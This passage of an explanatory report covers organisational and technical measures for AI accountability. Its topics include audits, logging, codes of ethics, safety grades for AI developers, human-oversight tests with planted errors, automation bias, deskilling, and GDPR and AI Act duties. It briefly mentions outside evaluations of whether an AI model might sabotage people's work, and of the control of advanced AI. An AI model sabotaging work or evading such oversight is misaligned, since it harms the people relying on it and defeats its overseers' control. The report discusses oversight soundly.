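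**Roles.** A company can name an owner for a system without giving that person any control over it. Bayerl and colleagues report that AIOLIA's medical partners saw two dangers. Accountability may be so widely shared that nobody is clearly responsible, or it may fall on individual doctors, who did not design the system and cannot fully control it. An assessor can check whether roles are followed in practice by asking who dealt with each of ten recent faults and comparing the answers with the job descriptions.

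In an **impact assessment**, a team writes down before launch whom a system could harm and what it will do about this. Whoever checks these assessments should look at their dates, because one written after launch can hardly influence the design, and at whether changes followed. If 30 assessments in a row led to no changes, either all 30 projects were harmless or nobody took the assessments seriously.

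**Training.** Xia and colleagues distinguish "trained" staff from "competent" staff, and recommend testing competence with exams, practical exercises and scenarios. For the phishing platform, a trainer could give managers an invented promotion file that includes a flag and see whether they ignore the flag. Managers who know they are being tested will probably behave better than usual, so the result is likely to overstate their competence.

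None of the 11 process metrics is specifically for appeals procedures. The two that deal with correcting problems are incident response and built-in redundancy (having backup components). Appeals need a separate check because a decision can be wrong for one person without a technical team considering it an incident.

The success rate of appeals is a misleading metric. In the earlier example with 2,000 employees, the platform flagged 480 people, 160 of them wrongly. If 12 people appeal and nine wrongly flagged employees win, the success rate is 75 per cent, but the procedure has corrected fewer than 6 per cent of the wrong flags. Most of the other wrongly flagged employees may not know that they have a flag or that they can appeal. The employer should therefore also measure how many flagged employees have heard of the procedure, for example with an anonymous survey.

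**Audits.** Internal auditors know the organisation but depend on its management, while external auditors are more independent but may see only what the organisation shows them. Xia and colleagues recommend using both, before launch, during use and after incidents. They also distinguish technical audits of data and code, empirical audits of inputs and outputs, and governance audits of procedures and decisions. An empirical audit, such as the yearly bias audit that New York City requires for some hiring tools, may not detect a manager's misuse of accurate results.

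**Ethics boards.** A board's minutes show that it met, but its influence depends on what management does with its advice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a grading of AI companies by outside experts, criticises OpenAI because its leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. Leaders may sometimes have good reasons to overrule a board, so a useful record would list each override and the reasons for it. An auditor could then count the overrides and check whether they cluster just before product launches.

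### What an audit needs from the logs

An auditor who examines an arrangement a year later depends on what people and software recorded at the time. To reconstruct one decision that involved the phishing platform, the auditor needs:

- the input data and their version
- the version of the model, with its settings and the cut-off for a flag
- the score, and any explanation that the platform displayed
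- the name of the person who saw the score, what they decided and why
- any later complaint, incident or correction

Software can record most of this automatically, but a person has to supply the reason for a decision. A reason written months later, when the auditor asks for it, is much weaker evidence. The log should also be hard to alter, and the employer has to keep it for at least as long as employees can appeal.

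To audit fairness, an auditor needs records of individual decisions and, for each version of the model, the number of workers the platform flagged and the number of those flags that were wrong, counted separately for office and field workers. For privacy, the log should include the ε of every published report, because the values add up across reports.

Developers often fail to log such figures. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 GitHub projects whose developers showed some concern for responsible AI. They found 5,733 calls to specialised libraries for privacy, fairness, security or explanation, of which 89.3 per cent were for privacy and 2.1 per cent for fairness. Developers commonly logged performance measures, such as the size of prediction errors, but their logs generally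 lacked fairness metrics, ε values and explanations of individual predictions. An auditor could use such logs to track a model's accuracy over time, but not to check whether more of the errors affected one group than another.

The percentages describe lines of code, so a few projects that use a privacy library heavily could account for much of the imbalance. Private companies may also keep better logs than open projects on GitHub. Foalem and colleagues propose a list of what to log. The practitioners they surveyed supported it, but only 22 people answered, 0.8 per cent of those invited.

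With suitable logs, an organisation can audit continuously rather than waiting for a yearly review. For example, a program could recalculate the wrong-flag rate for field staff every night and alert an auditor when it passes the threshold. These alerts would be useless if nobody read them, so the employer should also record who received each one and what they did about it.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

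Complete logs can show that a measure is in use, but establishing that it has an effect usually requires a comparison. One of the few experiments on software developers concerns the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and faced 11 dilemmas, each with two possible actions and an "unsure" option.

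The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, read a short version of it and could open the full text. The control group learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

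One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code of ethics (43 per cent) would have built such software, as would 21 of the 56 who did not have it (38 per cent).

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it looks, because the groups were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer people willing to build the software to 24 points more. On a dilemma about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals with the code chose one particular action, compared with 50 per cent of those without it, and even this gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

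The control group had also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. Reading a code briefly before a questionnaire is also quite different from working at a company that teaches, discusses and enforces one. In other professions, several earlier experiments found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect. McNamara and colleagues' result suggests that handing developers a code is unlikely to change their decisions dramatically.

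In a more encouraging side finding, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them would have built the software. Students who did not mention it were more willing to build it (p = 0.013). Knowing about the scandal may not explain this difference, because students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, it would be worth testing whether real cases work better in training than lists of rules.

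In a statement from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. Later research looked at the organisations where developers work. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) surveyed 54 AI practitioners and interviewed six for *Operationalising AI ethics*. Of those surveyed, 91 per cent thought it very important to design AI products ethically, but fewer than two-thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with a concern. Only 13 per cent thought company executives should bear some of the responsibility.

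The interviewees warned that people who feel responsible but lack support from senior leaders or a good whistleblowing policy risk retaliation and burnout. Morley and colleagues recruited a small sample through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages are only indicative. Still, the results suggest one reason why a code alone might do little, which is that a developer may know what is right but have nobody to tell.

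### Grading the developers of advanced AI

Recent evidence about whole companies consists mainly of grades. Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes and checks the decisions. A framework scores between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will".

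Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The criteria come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are not surprising. But a company that copied the best provision from its peers on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

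The latest grading, from July 2026, is by the Future of Life Institute. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven experts graded companies in the areas they knew, using evidence up to 3 June. They could decide how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

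The table shows the overall scores alongside those the Future of Life Institute (2025) had published in December, the July grades for two of the six areas, and SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− | B | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | 33% |
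| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C− | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− | D+ | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | F | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | D− | – |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | – |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | – |

Small changes in the grades between December and July mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts agreed. Both gradings place Anthropic and OpenAI above the other companies they have in common. They differ slightly on Meta and Google DeepMind, probably because SaferAI considers only what is in the framework.

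The institute's whistleblowing indicators come closest to separating whether a measure exists from whether it works in practice. They separately cover whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and what happens to employees who speak up. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. Meta's policy earned reasonable marks for quality, but the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the person bound by it to criticise the company. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had records that fell short of their policies, a problem that grading the policies alone would not have revealed.

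For most indicators, however, the institute relies on public documents and on what companies report about themselves. It acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) answered its survey.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) included a reply from only one company, Mistral, which objected that the grading penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Mistral's customers can adapt its models and add the controls they need, and the company sees a danger in letting a few firms decide in private what is safe for everyone.

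This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, because a provider that publishes its weights has less control over how people use the model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, since a company can have both whether or not it publishes its weights.

Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. This could make the grades harsher than another panel's, especially for existential safety. These views matter less for factual questions, such as whether a company has published a policy.

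Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He may be right, but the grades show little sign of this. The institute reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. Public grading did not prevent this, though nobody knows what the companies would have done without it.

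### Outside evaluators with inside access

Graders would not have to take official reports on trust if independent people could check the material behind them. Some companies now allow this for certain reports. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, an unredacted version of its report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of the report, with an appendix explaining how it did the reviews and how they differed. In May, METR (2026) did the same for a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates research. Readers can therefore see what changed between versions, and METR promised to publish another review if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected METR's opinion.

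Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but they at least have the evaluator's word as well as the companies'.

An evaluator could also let readers check how much access and freedom to publish it had. It could report how many documents, systems and interviews it requested, and how many of those requests the company refused. It could also list the reports it began and the reports it published, with the length of any delay and the number of redactions. Readers would also want to know what the refused requests concerned, because a company could grant 38 of 40 requests and refuse only the two about its most capable model.

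Evaluators such as METR still depend on the cooperation of the companies they examine. Payment can also compromise an evaluator. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered money to some outside testers of their models, and it now asks companies about financial ties in its survey. Even evaluators with broad access may have to take some answers on trust, because they may not know which system or document to ask for.

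### The charge of symbolic compliance

Some sociologists would expect all these arrangements to become empty rituals. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors cannot inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems of control. The organisation then learns to produce the paperwork auditors need, and may otherwise carry on as before. Certificates for AI management systems carry a similar risk, because an auditor can approve a company's procedures without testing its products.

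The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but left the meaning of compliance vague. Many employers wrote policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaints procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that courts came to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment, even when the structures did little to prevent discrimination. AI ethics principles are at least as vague as those laws, so AI companies have similar room to decide what counts as compliance. Morley and colleagues write that there are many ethics guides but few systems for checking compliance, which lets companies "ethics wash" without serious consequences.

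The invented incident team shows how this could happen even with good intentions. Its manager has to report the 48-hour figure every month, so the team deals first with the incidents it can close quickly. The figure rises to 95 per cent while a complicated leak stays open for weeks. The employees whose scores leaked are worse off than before, although everyone has followed the procedure.

Xia and colleagues give reasons to keep such procedures anyway. They say accountability requires that someone is responsible, that others can examine what that person did, and that people who suffer harm can get a remedy. No test of a model can provide these. Unlike the phishing platform's error rates, job descriptions, minutes and case files can show who approved the platform's use in promotions, whether anybody had warned against it, and whether the employee who lost a promotion got a hearing.

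A procedure also helps people hold an organisation to account, because without one the employer could call any delay normal. An employee who waits three weeks for a correction can point to the 48-hour rule, and a works council can ask why six incidents were late.

Power's and Edelman's criticism applies most strongly when an outsider accepts that a procedure works because it exists. A regulator or customer can reduce this risk by giving little credit for documents alone, choosing for itself which cases to examine, and speaking to the people the procedure is meant to protect. To check the incident team's work, it would ask the affected employees when the leak of their scores stopped and compare their answers with the times in the file.

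## Human oversight, which needs both kinds

Human oversight means that a person checks what an AI system recommends or does, and can change, stop or reverse it. It needs both technical and organisational measures, because engineers can build an override button, but the organisation must decide who is allowed to use it.

In AIOLIA's car-safety case, for example, engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis to list the ways a car's controls could cause an accident. An AI tool suggests entries, and the engineers accept or reject each one. The table pairs what the tool must supply with what the employer must supply.

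| The system supplies | The organisation supplies | With only the system's part | With only the organisation's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence signals that mark doubtful suggestions | Time to check them | Engineers see the warning but approve the suggestion because the release is due | Engineers spend as long on the safe suggestions as on the doubtful ones |
| Explanations | Training in the task and in the tool's typical errors | Engineers mistake a fluent explanation for proof | Engineers know what errors look like but cannot see the reason for a suggestion |
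| Pause and override functions | Authority to use them | Engineers wait for a manager's permission | An engineer rejects a suggestion that the tool has already passed on |
| Records of each decision | No penalty for disagreeing | Engineers approve doubtful suggestions so that the log does not make them look difficult | Engineers disagree freely, but nobody can find out whether they were right |

Authority also has to be clear. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs, even when the AI confidently offers to make them. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), an organisation that treats AI as authoritative gives its staff the impression that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. Staff may then not use an override button, even if it is well designed.

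### How AIOLIA classified oversight

AIOLIA counts eight technical measures for human oversight and no organisational ones. Yet Bayerl and colleagues list several organisational measures for the same principle in their summary of the six cases, including defined oversight roles, training for reviewers, approval procedures and rules for passing a problem to someone more senior.

The count covers only the car-safety case, where oversight was a separate principle, and even there the zero looks like a mistake. Two of the nine entries under human oversight in the partners' forms are headed "Organisational measure". One assigns responsibility by role, and the other calls for clear documentation.

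The headings are not very informative either. Manual override is listed under technical measures, while its description includes training users and writing procedures for when to override. Assigning responsibility is listed under organisational measures, but it relies on access controls and digital signatures. Most entries need work from both engineers and managers, so the heading may only show which part the partners thought of first.

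A manager who read only the count could conclude that oversight is a job for engineers. It would be safer to label these entries as mixed measures and name a person responsible for each part.

### A test with planted errors

The override rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers reject, is a poor measure of oversight, as an invented test shows. Two teams of safety engineers review the same 200 suggestions from the AI tool. A tester has planted errors in 20 of them, and experts have confirmed that the other 180 are correct.

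| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct suggestions overridden | 10 of 180 (5.6%) | 2 of 180 (1.1%) |
| **Override rate** | **18 of 200 (9%)** | **18 of 200 (9%)** |
| Over-reliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Under-reliance | 10 of 180 (5.6%) | 2 of 180 (1.1%) |

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Team B does better on both, although the two teams have the same override rate of 9 per cent. A team that rejected 18 suggestions at random would also have that rate, and would catch about two of the errors. An assessor needs to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a team could reduce its over-reliance to zero by rejecting everything.

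Team A's review makes the analysis slightly worse, assuming that overriding a wrong suggestion always corrects it and overriding a correct one always introduces an error. Team A misses 12 errors and adds 10, so 22 of the 200 entries are wrong after its review, compared with 20 before. Team B's review leaves only six wrong.

Whether a review helps therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors and wrongly override a share *w* of the correct outputs, they reduce the number of errors only when the tool's error rate is above:

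*w* / (*c* + *w*)

This is about 12 per cent for Team A and 1.4 per cent for Team B. If the tool's error rate fell to 1 per cent, even Team B would add more errors than it removed. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. In car safety, a missed hazard may kill someone, while a needless rejection may waste only an hour of work, so a review can be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors.

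With 20 planted errors, the test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors each team catches. The 95 per cent Wilson interval is 22 to 61 per cent for Team A and 58 to 92 per cent for Team B. Team B is probably better, but the employer could not conclude that it catches at least three-quarters of errors.

The test also covers only one kind of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. To test for omissions, the tester could delete a few real hazards from the tool's list and see whether the engineers add them back.

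Some of the errors that Team A accepted may have nothing to do with trust in AI, since the engineers might have made the same mistakes alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a metric that counts only the cases in which a person's first judgement was right and wrong advice overturned it. Suppose Team A's engineers had first judged the 20 cases without the tool and got 14 right, then changed six of those answers to wrong ones after seeing its suggestions. The metric would count those six errors, and the other six would have been the engineers' own.

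AIOLIA's car-safety partners proposed a similar test as a permanent safeguard. The software plants contradictory suggestions among the tool's own, and if an engineer rates one as correct, it blocks the report until there is a deeper review or further authorisation. In an audit, experts missed critical contradictions, such as putting the car into reverse while it was parking forwards, because they assumed that the AI was right. According to one entry, engineers under time pressure approved suggestions in batches and missed 100 per cent of the high-priority planted errors. That entry doesn't give the number of engineers or errors, and another gives the figure as "up to 100%", so it is more useful as a warning than as an estimate.

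A planted-error test needs support from management as well as software. Engineers should know that tests take place, but not when. If managers punish every missed error, engineers may protect themselves by rejecting too many suggestions. Planted errors should also be about as rare as errors in normal work, because people who expect an error in every ten suggestions are likely to check more carefully than usual. This makes testing slow. At one planted error per 100 suggestions, a team has to review 2,000 suggestions to encounter 20 planted errors.

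### Evidence from governments and employers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The Act explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Requiring a person to check the output does not remove this tendency.

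In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but most of the evidence suggests they cannot. The policies also make faulty algorithms look safe, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

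Green also discusses an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect use an algorithm's risk score. A technical fault produced wrong scores for some families, and the staff overrode many of those scores. They had grounds for doubting a score because they had other information about each case, which a reviewer who sees only the score would lack.

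Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case. A planted-error test could provide some of this evidence. If an agency's reviewers performed like Team A, it could not reasonably present them as a safeguard.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they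 could repay a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers explained how each AI weighed the applicants' characteristics. They also warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

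Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, but the generic AI led participants to favour men and discriminate against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice too readily, even though this result looks like automation bias. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants still chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The two findings are compatible, because advice that people often reject can still shift their decisions on average. The experiment therefore shows both over-reliance and under-reliance, which an override rate alone would not have revealed.

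The software had given participants explanations and complete freedom to disagree, but interviews with 13 of them suggest that the organisational part of oversight was missing. They put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

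In the Commission's summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but it simulated hiring and lending online and rewarded participants for picking strong performers, not for being fair. An employer that checks recruiters' decisions for discrimination might get better results.

### When review helps

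People review AI better when they know the subject and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four had tested experts on tasks that matched their real work. Five of the nine had used people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who had little reason to check the AI carefully. The studies that found bias among experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of it.

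These studies are few, and expertise is not always enough, since the car-safety engineers were also experts doing their own work. Time pressure may explain some of their failures, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on this as mixed, with some studies finding that people depend on automation more when they are short of time and others finding that they depend on it less. Giving reviewers more time is sensible, but an employer should test whether it helps them catch more errors.

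The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

This finding casts doubt on one of AIOLIA's safeguards. The car-safety partners sensibly wanted to abolish batch approval, but they also wanted engineers to write a comment whenever they rated a suggestion as anything other than "Correct and Useful". The partners estimate that up to 45 per cent of the tool's suggestions are correct but useless, so an engineer who rates suggestions honestly could have to write dozens of comments in a single analysis, while approving a suggestion would take only a click. A better rule would also require a reason for some approvals, chosen at random, so that approving is not always easier.

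An AI's explanations do not reliably help people judge its recommendations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites research suggesting that explanations help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, an explanation that points to one line of a car's specification takes a minute to check, but checking a page of plausible reasoning may take as long as doing the original analysis.

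*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This measure is both technical and organisational, because the software has to hide the recommendation and the employer has to accept a slower review. If the employer keeps the same deadlines, engineers may enter any answer to reveal the recommendation.

Medicine provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their scans or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. It did not increase the share of healthy women wrongly identified as possible cancer cases. The task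 was narrow, the readers were specialists, and they worked within an established screening programme.

The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, so it does not show that radiologists notice when the AI is wrong. In smaller studies that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In one trial, doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice, although we cannot tell whether they would have done worse without the course.

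Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4, a much older model than today's, scored 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent. This is one trial with written cases, but it suggests that a person who makes the final decision can lose much of the benefit of an accurate system.

### Deskilling

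Reviewers can catch errors only as long as they could do at least part of the task themselves. Deskilling is the loss of this ability through reliance on AI. AIOLIA's car-safety partners feared that engineers would become "passive validators" of the tool's suggestions. They also feared that companies would replace experienced engineers with cheaper staff who cannot detect subtle errors, which would deskill the organisation even if no individual lost any skill.

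The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

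| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. A moderate loss is still possible, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the size of the Polish one. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed any decline in the doctors' ability to find those.

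AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI went on to score better on quality measures. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

The studies disagree, so an employer should measure its own staff's skills. It should take a baseline before the tool arrives, since nobody can reconstruct one later. The car-safety team could then analyse a few systems each year with the tool switched off, and an independent expert could count the hazards the engineers missed. For this, the employer needs a tool that can be switched off, and it must give the engineers extra time because the analyses will take longer without it.

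## What laws, standards and testing schemes require

Lawmakers paired technical and organisational measures long before there were guidelines on AI ethics. West Germany's Federal Data Protection Act of 1977 had a section titled "technical and organisational measures", and its annex listed ten controls. These included keeping unauthorised people away from the machines that processed personal data and arranging the organisation to suit data protection. The law required a measure only if the effort was in reasonable proportion to the protection.

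The EU took up the pairing in its Data Protection Directive of 1995 and kept it in the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Three of the GDPR's articles require "appropriate technical and organisational measures" from the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data:

- Article 24: measures to comply with the regulation as a whole, and to be able to demonstrate this
- Article 25: measures that build data protection into a system's design and default settings
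- Article 32: measures that keep personal data secure

The GDPR does not define technical and organisational measures or prescribe a mix of them. Article 32 lists encryption and "a process for regularly testing, assessing and evaluating the effectiveness" of the measures as examples. An employer that restricts access to phishing scores will therefore usually have to check whether the restriction works.

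### Who has to prove that a measure is appropriate

In July 2019, the media reported that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody would misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

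On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the GDPR (case C-340/21). *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a legal commentary, calls the resulting judgment the first specifically about those requirements.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a successful attack does not by itself prove that a controller's security measures were inappropriate, because the GDPR requires controllers to reduce risks, not to prevent every breach. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. If the people whose data leaked had to prove the opposite, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect. They would also rarely have the evidence, since the controller holds the logs and security tests.

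A national court assesses in two stages whether a controller's measures are appropriate. It first identifies the risks, including how likely and how severe they are. It then decides whether the measures suit those risks, considering the state of the art, the cost, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The controller has some discretion, but the court must look beyond the controller's intentions and examine what the measures consist of, how the controller applied them, and their practical effects. An auditor who checks a measure's existence, operation and effect examines much the same things.

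The Court also held that national rules cannot require an expert report in every case and that a judge cannot treat one as conclusive. A recent review by an independent authority may make a report unnecessary.

If hackers published employees' phishing scores and one employee sued, the employer could not rely on a written access policy alone. It would need evidence such as permission settings, access logs and security test results. It also could not escape liability just because criminals were responsible. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), the employee's fear of misuse could itself count as damage.

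The judgment is about security, so it does not settle how a court would assess a fairness metric. But the GDPR's accountability rule also covers fairness and transparency, so a controller may well bear the same burden of proof for them.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The GDPR applies only to personal data. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The phishing platform would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. The table covers six of the Act's central articles. The last column is an interpretation, since the Act does not sort its duties this way.

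| Article | Who has the duty | Main content | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify risks, reduce them and test the system throughout its life | Mixed |
| 10, data | Provider | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Mostly technical |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Mixed |
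| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Reach suitable levels and state the accuracy metrics in the instructions | Mostly technical |
| 17, quality management | Provider | Keep written policies and procedures, and say who is responsible for what | Organisational |
| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, keep logs and inform workers | Mostly organisational |

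Two of these articles explicitly require both technical and organisational measures. Article 15 requires them for resilience to errors and faults ("Technical and organisational measures shall be taken in this regard"), although the article looks like a list of engineering requirements. Article 26 requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system according to its instructions.

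Article 14 uses different terms for a similar pairing of oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that it identifies for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a metric. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Because the provider sets the threshold before testing, it cannot fit the threshold to its results, but it still chooses both the metric and the threshold. The developer of the phishing platform, for example, could test only for equal error rates, and the platform would pass.

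### What applies now and what the EU postponed

None of the six articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council changed the timetable in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the main dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
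|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for certain older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

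For another year, employees who are given a phishing score will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and employment law. Some will wait longer, because systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

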